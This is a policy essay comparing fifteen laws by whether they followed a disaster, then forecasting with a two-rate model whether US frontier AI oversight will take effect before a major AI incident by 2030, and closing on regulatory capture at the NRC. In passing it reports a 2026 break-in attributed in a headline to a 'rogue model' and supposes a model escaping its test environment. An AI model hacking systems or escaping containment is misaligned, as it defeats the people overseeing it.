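Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues (2017) acknowledge in *Recalibrating risk*, the book's concluding chapter, that the book cannot show how often disasters lead to regulation, because its editors picked cases where some change usually followed. They suggest that Hurricanes Katrina and Sandy and American mass shootings may have produced no significant regulatory change, and name the acid rain program of 1990 as a reform with no crisis before it. Another of the editors, Wiener (2014), raised the possibility in an earlier work, also titled *Recalibrating Risk*, that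 an accident seems more scandalous in a safer society. If so, public pressure for a rule would be a poor guide to the size of the danger.

In *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007), Carpenter and Sin called the link between tragedy and regulation a "commonplace assertion" that they thought scholars had hardly examined. They described it as an alternative to capture theory, which holds that industries obtain regulation for their own benefit. Their test case was the American drug law of 1938.

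### The drug law of 1938

The bill that became the 1938 Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act was already four years old when the first patients died from Elixir Sulfanilamide in the autumn of 1937. Advocates of an AI regulator often say these deaths led to the law. Javorsky, in *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence*, calls them the scandal that "converted science into policy."

In the spring of 1933, Rexford Tugwell, an assistant secretary of agriculture, had FDA officials and three outside lawyers draft the bill that became the 1938 act. Cavers, one of the lawyers, explains in *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938* that the group kept to the FDA's existing job of catching offenders after the event. A licensing system would have protected consumers better, but Cavers thought Congress would never have accepted one and doubted that anyone yet knew how to run one.

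Even the milder bill had many opponents. Makers of patent medicines fought the FDA's power to seize a product in many places at once. Apple growers wanted judges to be able to overrule the government's limits on lead and arsenic from insecticides. The Federal Trade Commission lobbied to keep control of advertising, and in June 1936 the House sided with it by 190 votes to 70, which killed the bill for that Congress. Most newspapers, which had advertising to protect, ignored the legislation. Cavers found one front-page mention of it in five years of the *New York Times*, in a story about a disturbance in the Senate galleries.

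The deaths led to a new provision in the bill. Cavers thought the earlier versions might well not have prevented the deaths, because the FDA could still have acted only once the elixir was on sale. Senator Royal Copeland, the bill's sponsor and a physician, therefore introduced a separate measure barring the sale of new drugs until the government had found them not unsafe. Representative Virgil Chapman wrote a fuller version, which the House committee put into the main bill. Congress had now accepted a limited form of the advance control that the drafters had thought hopeless in 1933.

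Opponents still won on other points. In early 1938, only months after the poisonings, Congress left the regulation of advertising with the Federal Trade Commission. The apple growers then persuaded a House committee to let any one of more than 80 district courts block a regulation nationwide. Agriculture Secretary Henry Wallace said he would rather keep the old law than accept that clause. Negotiators from the two chambers softened the clause in June, and President Roosevelt signed the act two weeks later.

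It is hard to say how much the Elixir Sulfanilamide deaths of 1937 sped up passage of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938. According to an official FDA history, public outcry propelled the bill through Congress. Cavers, writing within months of its passage, thought there had seldom been reason to doubt that some law would pass, and suspected that few Americans knew one had. He had helped write the bill and may have overrated the role of persistence. But the Senate had passed versions in 1935 and 1937, and the House in 1936, all before the elixir went on sale. Without the deaths, Congress would probably have passed a weaker law, and perhaps a later one.

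### The drug law of 1962

Senator Estes Kefauver's original complaint was about drug prices. His hearings, which began in December 1959, found that Upjohn charged patients 14 cents for a diabetes pill that cost one cent to make. *The price of pills* (Wilkening, 2019) describes the bill that came out of 17 months of testimony. The bill would have required drug companies to license their patents to competitors after three years for an 8% fee. To stop companies from patenting trivial variations, it would have required new drugs to work better than older ones. It would also have had the FDA judge whether drugs worked.

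The industry presented the bill as an attack on free enterprise, a damaging charge during the Cold War. The American Medical Association insisted that only practicing doctors could decide whether a drug worked. The Kennedy administration backed away. Kefauver had asked the FDA what it wanted in the bill, but its officials expected him to fail, partly because his committee did not normally handle drug safety. Rankin, one of those officials, recalls the attitude in the National Library of Medicine's interview *Winton Rankin* (1974) as "Let's humor the gentleman and he'll go away eventually."

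In June 1962 administration officials met Senator Kefauver's opponents without him and agreed on a much weaker version of his drug bill. The next month the *Washington Post* reported how Frances Kelsey had kept thalidomide off the American market. Kennedy now wanted a strong law quickly, and the FDA supplied safety provisions. In October both houses passed the bill unanimously, without Kefauver's patent and price controls.

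The Kefauver-Harris Amendments are best known for requiring proof that a drug works, which had little to do with thalidomide. Thalidomide was an effective sedative, and Frances Kelsey of the FDA had been able to block its approval under the old law. But the disaster did expose a lack of control over drugs still being tested. The manufacturer had given thalidomide to about 1,200 American doctors without the FDA's knowledge, and the FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development* (2012) reports 17 babies born with deformities in the United States. The new law responded directly to this problem by requiring informed consent from people in drug trials.

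Wilkening notes that the requirements of the 1962 Kefauver-Harris Amendments lengthened drug development, and that in 1984 Congress extended patents on new drugs to make up for time spent in approval.

### What a disaster adds to a bill

In both cases Congress had a draft bill, a sponsor and a long record of hearings before the scandal became public. Each scandal sped up passage, which then took about eight months in 1937–38 and three months in 1962. The scandals also led to stronger safety provisions, but the sponsors still failed to achieve other aims, such as control of advertising in the 1930s and lower prices in the 1960s.

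People who already have a bill drafted are best placed to use a disaster to get it passed, and they often work for the regulator. Reason's *The Conquering Bureaucracy*, a review of Daniel Carpenter's history of the FDA, says Carpenter documents how officials exploited opportunities to widen their influence. *Path dependency and the rescuing of the biomedical research enterprise* is harsher, calling both drug laws "crisis-driven regulatory panic." That is unfair to bills that Congress had been considering for years, but it partly fits the late additions, because Copeland's measure on new drugs passed the Senate without debate.

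Planning for aviation reform also began before a disaster. In early 1956, President Eisenhower appointed Edward Curtis, a Kodak executive, to plan a modern air traffic system. That June, two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, where controllers were not responsible for keeping them apart, and 128 people died. Curtis recommended a single independent aviation agency in May 1957, but Congress did not act on it until airliners had collided with military jets in April and May 1958. Senator Mike Monroney introduced his bill the day after the May collision, and Eisenhower signed it in August.

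### Rules that came early

Aircraft makers and would-be airlines asked for the Air Commerce Act of 1926. Anybody could fly passengers in any machine, stunt pilots kept crashing at fairs, and more than 30 pilots had died carrying mail for the Post Office. Investors and insurers were nervous. In September 1925 a Navy airship broke up over Ohio, killing 14, and President Coolidge appointed a board to review aviation policy. The board backed a civil aviation bureau in the Commerce Department. The act required pilots and aircraft to pass federal inspection, and it also told the department to foster the industry. It is therefore a precedent both for early action and for giving one office a dual mandate to regulate and promote an industry.

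Congress split up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974, when no accident at a commercial American reactor had injured the public. There had been warnings, though. Part of the fuel melted at the Fermi 1 plant near Detroit in 1966, and in small-scale tests in 1970 emergency cooling water failed to reach a mock reactor core. The split suited both the critics who wanted tougher licensing and President Nixon, who wanted faster energy development.

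Biologists worried about their own recombinant DNA experiments before anyone was known to have been hurt. Paul Berg of Stanford had planned to put DNA from a monkey tumor virus into bacteria that live in the human gut, but shelved the plan after colleagues objected. In 1974 he and other leading researchers called for a voluntary halt to the riskiest work. About 140 scientists met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 to agree on precautions, and the National Institutes of Health issued guidelines in 1976.

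Many of the scientists at Asilomar hoped to avoid stricter outside rules. Congress considered more than a dozen bills but passed none. The NIH guidelines bound researchers who depended on its grants, but not private companies. The NIH also funded much of the research, which makes Asilomar a weak example of independent oversight, though a good one of early restraint.

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that CFCs, the gases in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone that blocks ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978. British scientists reported a severe springtime loss of ozone over Antarctica in 1985, and two years later governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to halve CFC production by the end of the century. The chief American negotiator, Richard Benedick, later played down the influence of this ozone hole because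 scientists had not yet established its cause, but the delegates probably still had it in mind.

DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, had fought regulation for years but came out for international limits in 1986. It faced possible American rules that its foreign rivals could ignore, and it could sell substitutes. These motives fit capture theory better than the idea that public outrage leads to regulation, yet the resulting treaty, the Montreal Protocol, worked. Industry support is therefore a reason to read a rule carefully, but not enough to show that the rule is bad.

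### Fifteen laws and rules compared

The categories below depend on what happened in the same field during the ten years before a rule was adopted. "After a disaster" means that a single event or product had killed or maimed at least ten people, or cost at least $1 billion, and that supporters used it to argue for the rule. "After a warning shot" means that only smaller accidents, near misses or documented damage had occurred. "Before" means that supporters had no such harm to point to. Military accidents don't count toward civilian rules.

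| Law or rule | What came first | Code |
|---|---|---|
| US Biologics Control Act, 1902 | Contaminated diphtheria antitoxin killed 13 children in St. Louis | After a disaster |
| US Pure Food and Drugs Act, 1906 | Exposés of quack medicines and meatpacking | After a warning shot |
| US Air Commerce Act, 1926 | Many small crashes | After a warning shot |
| Norway's drug approval law, 1928 | A flood of new medicines | Before |
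| US Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, 1938 | Elixir Sulfanilamide | After a disaster |
| US Food Additives Amendment, 1958 | Officials' worries about new chemicals | Before |
| US Federal Aviation Act, 1958 | Grand Canyon and two later collisions | After a disaster |
| US drug amendments, 1962 | Thalidomide | After a disaster |
| UK Medicines Act, 1968 | Thalidomide | After a disaster |
| US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 1974 | Fermi 1 and failed cooling tests | After a warning shot |
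| US recombinant DNA guidelines, 1976 | Scientists' worries about their own work | Before |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Ozone loss over Antarctica | After a warning shot |
| US Oil Pollution Act, 1990 | *Exxon Valdez* | After a disaster |
| US acid rain program, 1990 | Damage to lakes and forests | After a warning shot |
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act, 2002 | Enron | After a disaster |

Seven of the fifteen regulators were created after a disaster, five after a warning shot and three before either. So a slight majority were created before a disaster, but only a fifth before anything had visibly gone wrong.

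Some of these classifications are debatable. Balleisen and colleagues treat the acid rain program as a reform without a crisis, which is true if a crisis has to be sudden. Counting the Navy airship crash would move the 1926 act to the disaster group. The British act may have been more than a reaction to thalidomide. *A historical argument for regulatory failure in the case of Primodos* describes a debate that officials were already having quietly, and the act took effect only in 1971, about a decade after the tragedy.

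The bigger problem is how the laws on this list were chosen. Some are well known because they followed a disaster, and others were included because they are known exceptions, so the proportions don't measure how often such laws follow disasters. Adding the reforms that followed Three Mile Island, Bhopal, Piper Alpha, ValuJet, Deepwater Horizon, Fukushima and the 737 MAX would raise the disaster group from 7 of 15 to 14 of 22. Searching for successful but little-known rules could lower the share again.

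Looking only at disasters that preceded laws also leaves out disasters that produced none. In 1930 a poisonous batch of Jamaica ginger, a medicinal extract that Americans drank for its alcohol during Prohibition, paralyzed thousands. *Worms and Germs, Drink and Dementia* recounts that a victims' association claimed 30,000 members and sought federal compensation without success. Public policy did not change. In 1937 a different poisonous medicine, an elixir, killed about 105 people and led to major changes in federal drug law. Many of the elixir's victims were children, whereas even some of the ginger drinkers blamed only themselves. The other difference is that reformers in 1937 already had a bill in Congress that they could link to the scandal.

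A rule that prevents a disaster is easy to miss because no disaster leads historians to it. Thalidomide is an unusual case because other countries show what might have happened. The drug injured far fewer babies in the United States than in Europe, and Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer who withheld approval, was using powers that Congress had created after the elixir sulfanilamide deaths. Early legislation did not guarantee the same result. *Less Is More* dates compulsory drug approval in Sweden to 1935, three years before the American law, but Swedish regulators approved thalidomide, and it injured more than 100 children there.

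There is no such comparison for recombinant DNA. The NIH began relaxing its guidelines in 1978, and the feared epidemic never came. The original danger was probably small, but nobody in 1975 could have safely tested this by working without precautions.

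## The chance that frontier AI oversight is adopted before a major incident

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 was a warning shot by the standard applied to those fifteen laws. Nobody was hurt, and the known losses were some code and data. Congress could still require outside evaluation of frontier AI before something much worse happens, but the odds depend heavily on how one defines "require" and "much worse".

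### What would count

A forecast that people can score later needs two clearly defined events and a deadline:

- **Adoption:** A federal law requires a public agency or an independent organization to evaluate frontier models, and that requirement has taken effect.
- **Major incident:** One event kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in damage, and would not have happened without a frontier model.
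- **Deadline:** December 31, 2030.

The harm threshold is close to the one in the June draft of the Great American AI Act, as described in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*. The threshold leaves out harm that builds up one person at a time, such as suicides linked to chatbots. It would also be hard to apply to a cyberattack in which criminals used a model for only part of the work.

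Small changes to these definitions can settle the question immediately.

| Change to the definitions | Result as of December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Count a federal law as soon as it is on the books | Still open, but Congress could settle it in 2027 |
| Count state laws on signature | Adoption came first, because Illinois enacted yearly outside audits in July 2026 |
| Count state laws once in force | Still open until the Illinois audits begin in 2028 |
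| Count voluntary accords | Adoption comes first if the six companies hire auditors by December 31 |
| Count the July break-in as a major incident | The incident came first |
| Raise the threshold to 1,000 deaths or $100 billion | Still open, with better odds for adoption |

People who say that AI oversight has already arrived are usually counting state laws or voluntary agreements, while those who say it is too late to adopt oversight before a major incident usually count the events of July as one.

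### The response to the July break-in

OpenAI disclosed the break-in on July 21. Two days later, House members unveiled the AI Kill Switch Act (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled after hack by rogue model*). A kill-switch law would not count as adoption, because it could give the government the power to stop a model without requiring anyone to test it.

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act the same day. They had published its main provisions in June, so the break-in may have sped up the bill but did not inspire it.

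Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor, told Kahn and Forlini that the break-in might not lead to regulation by itself. But it came soon after the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model had alarmed officials, and he thought the two events together might. This fits Kingdon's view that disasters rarely put an issue on the policy agenda by themselves.

The prospects for Senate action on AI safety faded within a week. On September 10, Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, reported that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill within days. On September 15, Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, found no timetable for a vote on Kennedy's bill or those from Sanders and Hawley. The next day, Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, called the window for action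 before the midterms "essentially shut." In the House, Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the summer but none had reached the floor by September 17.

Americans for Responsible Innovation and 19 other groups sent their letter to Senate leaders on September 16. The groups ranged from Consumer Reports to the conservative Institute for Family Studies. They wanted binding standards and compulsory audits, and they wanted any federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed.

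President Trump and six AI companies signed their accord on September 29. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, notes that companies face no penalty for missing its deadlines. The accord could weaken the case for a law requiring companies to hire auditors, since the White House can now say that auditors are coming. It could also make such a law easier to pass, because companies that already pay for auditors have less reason to fight it.

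### The midterms and the president's veto

Democrats won both houses of Congress on November 3. The next day, Hashim (2026) wrote in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that they might end up with 56 Senate seats and as many as 261 House seats. He expected Congress to pass a bill in the first few months of 2027 that would be stronger than the July version of FRONTIER and require testing and approval of the most powerful models.

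Most bills need 60 votes to get past a Senate filibuster, so on Hashim's numbers four Republicans would have to join the Democrats. Trump also keeps his veto, as Revell (2026) points out in *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI*. Overriding it takes 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes, so 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives would have to join the Democrats. Until Trump leaves office in January 2029, an AI law therefore almost certainly needs his signature, or at least his decision to let it pass without one. His successor will be in office for nearly half of the four years before the deadline.

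What voters wanted is less clear. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) cites an NBC exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote. Hashim thinks AI decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Both could be true, because voters can care about an issue without changing sides over it. The poll also combined AI with data centers, so some of those voters may have been angry about electricity bills and had no opinion on model testing. Voters sided against the industry on 40 of 41 local data center measures, but those measures were not about outside evaluation.

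Hashim and colleagues report that voters in a poll commissioned for the 2028 election wanted the next president to support slowing AI down.

### The three bills and the turn away from preemption

Any of the three bills pending in December would count as adoption once its evaluation requirements took effect. Only SAFE AI has sponsors from both parties, and its sole Republican sponsor is Rep. Celeste Maloy. Obernolte has not formally joined Trahan's revised version of FRONTIER, though Trahan says they are still talking. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027.

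Preemption has been the main obstacle to a deal. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called the three-year clause in the June draft a "generational mistake." His group had already begun running advertisements in Trahan's home state of Massachusetts. In August, an opinion piece in Fortune (2026) warned that the dispute could hold up federal action. The Senate draft that Stan described in September would still have overridden state laws, and according to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic's October draft would too, at least in part.

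None of the three December bills would override stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues call "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable." Leaving those laws in place should make Democratic votes easier to get, but overriding state laws was the main thing that companies and many Republicans wanted from a federal law. According to Bullock, the Trump administration's engagement with AI safety before April consisted mainly of trying to override state laws. A president who cares about doing so could veto a bill that doesn't.

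Even a signed law might take effect too late. If Trump signed SAFE AI in April 2027, most of its duties would not apply until October 2028. A president would have to sign it by the end of June 2029 for those duties to begin before the deadline. The bill's early emergency power would not count as adoption, because it would not require testing.

### What forecasters have said

Kalshi and Polymarket take real-money bets on AI legislation. Manifold mostly uses play money, while Metaculus and the RAND Forecasting Initiative pool people's forecasts. Their questions differ in important ways:

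- Manifold's *When will a national law be in force in the US* is the closest match. It requires a law with safety evaluation or licensing that could stop a model.
- Manifold's *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order* also counts an executive order, provided it imposes a new safety requirement on private companies.
- Metaculus' *Will the community prediction be higher than 35.00% on 2025-08-29* (2025) gives the forecast for a law, regulation or executive order that mandates safety checks.
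- Kalshi's question, reproduced in Solflare's *Will AI regulation become law in 2026?* and ClearMarket's *Will AI regulation become law by the end of 2026?*, would count a law that merely barred language models from certain uses.
- Manifold's *Federal AI preemption passes by January 3, 2027?* counts even a law that overrides only some state AI rules.

| Question | Date of forecast | Probability | Forecasters |
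|---|---|---|---|
| National law with safety evaluation or licensing in force before 2027 (Manifold) | December 2025 | 49% | 4 |
| Same, before 2029 | December 2025 | 69% | 4 |
| Same, before 2031 | December 2025 | 71% | 4 |
| Law or executive order with a new safety requirement in 2026 (Manifold) | January 2026 | 37% | 3 |
| Same | May 2026 | 26% | 34 |
| Mandated safety checks before January 20, 2029 (Metaculus) | August 2025 | 35% | 46 on a companion question |
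| Law restricting language models by January 1, 2027 (Kalshi, from Solflare) | March 2026 | 32% | – |
| Same (from ClearMarket) | June 2026 | 17% | – |
| Federal preemption by January 3, 2027 (Manifold) | November 2025 | 38% | 6 |
| Same | March 2026 | 24% | 13 |

Struct's *U.S. enacts AI safety bill before 2027?* lists 597 traders on Polymarket's question. A law that only restricted how people used AI would be enough for a "yes" on that question, as it would on Kalshi's.

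The question that fits best has the least reliable forecast. In December 2025, its four traders still gave a 34% chance to a law being in force before January 1, 2026. They also gave a higher chance to a law before 2029 than to one before 2030, which is inconsistent because any law that meets the earlier deadline also meets the later one. The Metaculus forecast deserves more weight, but the conditions of its question are easier to meet. Every forecast in the table was made before the July break-in and the midterms.

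Earlier forecasts that have resolved were mostly pessimistic and correct. The final forecast in the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the U.S. federal government enact legislation that substantively regulates* was a 1% chance of such a law before 2026. Quiver Quantitative recorded a 6% price on Kalshi for a similar question, and the contract in Robinhood's *AI regulation becomes federal law in 2025* later sold for one cent. No qualifying law passed. The forecasts' accuracy is weak evidence of skill, because "no" was an easy prediction while Congress and the president showed little interest in regulating AI.

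Forecasts of AI catastrophes are less useful because they usually concern much larger events. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people, including AI experts and forecasters with strong records, for the chance that AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by 2100. The median AI expert said 12% and the median top forecaster about 2%. An event with 51 deaths could be far more likely, but we can't tell from these answers how much more.

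### A two-rate calculation

A simple model treats adoption and a major incident as two independent events, each with a constant yearly rate. Call the rate of adoption *a* and the rate of a major incident *d*. The chance that neither has happened after *T* years is e^(−(a+d)T). When one of them has happened, adoption was first in a/(a+d) of cases. The chance that adoption comes first within *T* years is therefore:

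**a/(a+d) × (1 − e^(−(a+d)T))**

With *a* = 0.2, *d* = 0.1 and *T* = 4, adoption comes first in 47% of cases and the incident in 23%. Neither happens in the remaining 30%.

The rates are only illustrative, but some evidence suggests they are plausible. Metaculus' 35% chance of a looser kind of adoption over about three years and five months implies a rate of about 0.13 a year, before the midterms improved the odds.

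The rate of ordinary computer disasters gives a rough guide to *d*. According to published estimates, at least five attacks or failures between 2017 and 2025 each cost more than $1 billion: WannaCry, NotPetya, the Change Healthcare hack, CrowdStrike's faulty update and the attack on Jaguar Land Rover. That is a little more than one every two years. If a frontier model were a necessary cause of one in five such events, *d* would be about 0.11 from computer disasters alone.

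No incident on record clearly meets the threshold, but that rules out few values of *d*. Even if *d* had been 0.3 since ChatGPT came out in November 2022, the chance of no major incident by now would have been 30%.

The formula assumes that a law takes effect as soon as the president signs it. SAFE AI would take effect 18 months after signing, so for adoption to come first, he would have to sign it within two and a half years, with no major incident before it took effect. If *a* is taken as the rate of signing instead, the chance that adoption comes first falls from 47% to 30%.

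Warning shots break the assumption that the two events are independent. A model that escapes its test environment gives Congress a reason to act, which raises *a*. The escape may also mean that models are becoming harder to control, in which case *d* is higher than people thought.

Suppose two futures are equally likely. In a quiet one, *a* is 0.1 and *d* is 0.03. In a turbulent one, with frequent warning shots, *a* is 0.4 and *d* is 0.3. Adoption comes first in 31% of quiet futures and 54% of turbulent ones, for an average of 42%. Putting the average rates into the formula would give 49%. Congress moves faster in the turbulent future because it is under more pressure to legislate, but a major incident is also likely to come sooner.

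The effect of a warning shot also fades. If Congress pays attention for six months and then turns to other issues, *a* rises and then falls, so treating the rise as permanent would overstate the chance of a law.

### Why Congress might act early

Congress has detailed bills ready, as it did before the drug scandals of 1937 and 1962. It has also had two warnings, the July break-in and the scare over Mythos, and its new majority has promised to act. Some Republicans want safeguards too. Hashim and colleagues cite an op-ed in which Rep. Nathaniel Moran argues that his party should respond to voters' worries about AI with rules that still let companies move fast.

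Industry opposition may also be weakening. Gage reports that AI safety and populist campaign groups spent $44.4 million on the midterms, compared with $27.9 million from groups allied with the technology industry. Hashim expects companies to soften their opposition further as they prepare for a possible Democratic president.

Trump is closer to accepting an oversight law than his official position suggests. His administration has already used export controls against Anthropic. According to Kahn and Forlini, OpenAI said the government also asked it to hold back the initial release of GPT-5.6 Sol, which became widely available on July 9 after talks about its safeguards. Since Trump already intervenes in releases, he might accept a law that gives him firmer legal grounds to do so, especially if his own Commerce Secretary would administer it.

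### Why it might not

Congress has a poor record of regulating technology. In June 2026, a selective tracker from the law firm Steptoe (2026) listed one enacted federal AI law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which deals with intimate images published without consent. After the 2016 election, lawmakers held years of hearings about social media without passing meaningful rules. Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026) relays the journalist Casey Newton's warning that Congress could also fail to pass meaningful rules for AI, leaving judges and juries to do most of the regulating.

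Data centers are also an easier target for politicians, who can point to a project they blocked, whereas few voters would notice a well-run evaluation. Democrats could spend their first year on data centers and investigations and still tell voters they had acted on AI.

The biggest reason for doubt is that Trump can veto a bill that lacks preemption and point to his accord as the alternative. Democrats might then prefer to campaign on the issue in 2028 and write a stronger law under the next president. Even if that worked, the new law might not take effect until 2030, after more than three years of increasingly capable models. Hashim and colleagues report that early in December 2026 the National Security Agency called for immediate upgrades to cryptography after disclosures from OpenAI and Anthropic. This suggests that *d* may be rising before any law is in place.

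### A reasoned range

The midterms and the three bills justify a higher signing rate than Metaculus implies, but not a very high one, given the veto and Congress's record. The table covers the four years to the end of 2030 and allows for a delay before the evaluation requirement takes effect.

| Case | Signing rate | Incident rate | Delay | Adoption first | Incident first | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
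| Slow | 0.2 | 0.15 | 18 months | 27% | 40% | 33% |
| Middle | 0.3 | 0.1 | 12 months | 47% | 25% | 27% |
| Fast | 0.4 | 0.1 | 12 months | 56% | 24% | 20% |

A reasonable estimate of the chance that oversight is adopted before a major incident is about 30 to 55%. In the middle case, there is a 45% chance that a president signs a law by the end of 2028, which is less confident than Hashim's prediction for early 2027. The incident rate is the least reliable input because it depends on a guess that AI would cause one in five large computer disasters.

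Several events would move the estimate:

- **A signature.** If Trump signed SAFE AI in 2027 with no major incident so far, the chance of adoption first would rise to about 86% at the middle incident rate. Congress could raise it further by shortening the 18-month delay.
- **A veto that Congress could not override.** If no law followed until Trump's successor took office, the middle case would fall to about 17%, unless the new president moved unusually fast.
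- **Republican sponsors.** Obernolte's return to FRONTIER would be a good sign, and four or more Republican senators on a bill would be a better one.
- **A dangerous model with published weights.** Nobody could recall it. If that tripled the incident rate to 0.3, the middle case would fall from 47% to 31%, even if Congress moved no more slowly.

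## How regulators created after disasters weaken

If Congress passes one of the AI bills, the regulator it empowers will have to keep working long after most legislators have turned to other subjects. Many regulators lose staff, money, powers or independence over time, a process known as decay. Some of these losses come from neglect and others from policies that a government openly defends.

### Why agencies lose strength

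The economist Anthony Downs argued in 1972 that public concern about a problem tends to rise and fall in a regular pattern. A dramatic event alarms people and they demand action, but then they learn what a solution would cost, get discouraged or bored, and move on. Downs thought that agencies founded at the peak usually survive and keep doing some good. Hogwood (1985) compared this account with changes in American government organizations and found that reorganization peaked during or just after the period of greatest concern. Governments also typically replaced the bodies they first set up.

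Regulated companies keep following a regulator's work after the public loses interest. In 1955 the political scientist Marver Bernstein used this difference to explain how regulatory commissions age. In his theory, a young commission has a crusading staff and the support of reformers. The reformers drift away, lawsuits wear the staff down, and the commission ends up dealing mainly with the companies it regulates and eventually protects them. Bernstein drew partly on an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, a railroad lawyer, advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the Interstate Commerce Act. Olney wrote that the older the Interstate Commerce Commission got, the more it would take "the business and railroad view of things."

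Carpenter and Moss (2014) point out in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* that Olney's letter shows only what one lawyer with a stake in the matter expected. Budget records also give reasons to doubt the life-cycle theory of agencies. Weingast (1978) compared several agencies' appropriations with the predictions of rival theories and found that groups other than the regulated producers had influenced the appropriations. He thought this ruled out the life-cycle theory, though he called his results tentative.

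Even a young agency can weaken in other ways. Its experts may leave for industry jobs, and may go easy on a future employer before they leave. Legislators can cut its budget, and an agency short of staff may let companies do more of their own checking. A president can replace its leaders or take over its decisions.

### The evidence needed to call it capture

Carpenter and Moss define capture as regulation that an industry repeatedly and deliberately directs away from the public interest and toward the industry's own. They say a claim of capture needs a definition of the public interest that could be proved wrong, a shift in policy away from that interest, and evidence that the industry deliberately caused an appreciable part of the shift, not just that it benefited. In 2011 Meredith Baker left the Federal Communications Commission for a senior job at Comcast, months after voting to approve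 the company's merger with NBC Universal. Carpenter and Moss treat her move as an example of plausible but unproven capture.

The Davis-Besse nuclear plant offers stronger evidence of capture. In late 2001 Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) staff drafted an order to shut the plant by the end of the year so it could be inspected for cracks. The owner wanted more time, and the NRC let the plant run until February 2002. Workers then found the hole in the reactor's lid. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had allowed the delay largely to save the owner money, a conclusion the NRC's chairman disputed. Even if the inspector general was right, this was a single decision, and capture under Carpenter and Moss's definition has to be consistent or repeated.

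Elected officials can also push a regulator toward industry. *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, by Moss and Carpenter, cites research by Christopher Carrigan, who found that voters and legislators had added to the pressure on the Minerals Management Service, the old offshore agency, to favor oil production. When an administration openly loosens a rule and explains why, the change may be a bad mistake, but it is deliberate reform unless there is evidence that the industry steered it.

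They also distinguish strong capture, in which the public would be better off with no regulator or a completely new one, from weak capture, in which the regulator still does more good than harm. They suspect that most cases are weak. If so, Senator Hawley's 2023 warning that agencies "usually get captured" is a reason to design an AI agency carefully but a poor argument against creating one.

### Nuclear licensing under presidential control

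In February 2025 President Trump ordered independent agencies to send their significant rules to the White House for review. On May 23 he signed Executive Order 14300, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, under which the NRC's mission "shall include facilitating nuclear power while ensuring reactor safety." This restores some of the dual mandate Congress ended in 1974, although Congress itself had told the NRC in 2024 not to restrict nuclear power's benefits unnecessarily.

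The NRC lost more than 10% of its staff in a year, according to *How the NRC lost its independence* (Camacho, 2026). About a third of those who left took government buyouts. A senior lawyer from the Department of Energy, which promotes nuclear power, sits on a committee that steers the NRC's overhaul. Three unnamed current officials said that the NRC makes major decisions only with the consent of that department or the White House. The commissioners' formal powers appear unchanged.

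Several of the new rules speed up licensing or narrow the checks on it:

- The 2025 order requires the NRC to set fixed deadlines, including 18 months for a new reactor, as the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Directs Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025) explains.
- A final rule from the NRC lets companies rely on safety approvals that the Energy Department or the Department of War gave to demonstration reactors.
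- In October 2026 the NRC set a target of about six months for the simplest contested hearings, Newsroom America reported.
- In November it limited reviews by its independent committee of reactor experts to safety-significant issues, including "truly novel or noteworthy" technologies, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026).

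Supporters of the overhaul say that slow licensing had stifled the industry. The American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear EOs* (2026) lists results from the first year, including a construction permit for TerraPower's Natrium plant and a license renewal for the Robinson plant in less than 12 months. Camacho reports that safety advocates blame cheap natural gas, scarce financing and other factors outside the NRC's control. One of them, Ed Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, called the overhaul an experiment that would test whether regulation had really been the obstacle. White House review has also caused delays. NRC commissioners were ready to publish a draft rule on fusion in May 2025, but it was still under review the following February.

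Michael Livermore and Richard Revesz, contributors to Carpenter and Moss's book, make a serious argument that White House review protects agencies from capture, because an office that reviews rules from the whole government is hard for any one industry to control. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance gives reasons for the NRC's old exemption from that review, including the specialized knowledge its rules require and the danger of changing them with each election. Livermore and Revesz's argument is weak when the White House is promoting the industry, as it was in 2025, when it wanted new reactors quickly, partly to power AI datacenters.

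Venture capitalists had attacked the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and nuclear startups gained from the changes, so capture by industry is plausible. The evidence for presidential control is much clearer. It is too early to judge the effect on safety, because serious reactor accidents are so rare that a couple of years without one would be likely even under poor oversight.

### An accident board that Congress keeps saving

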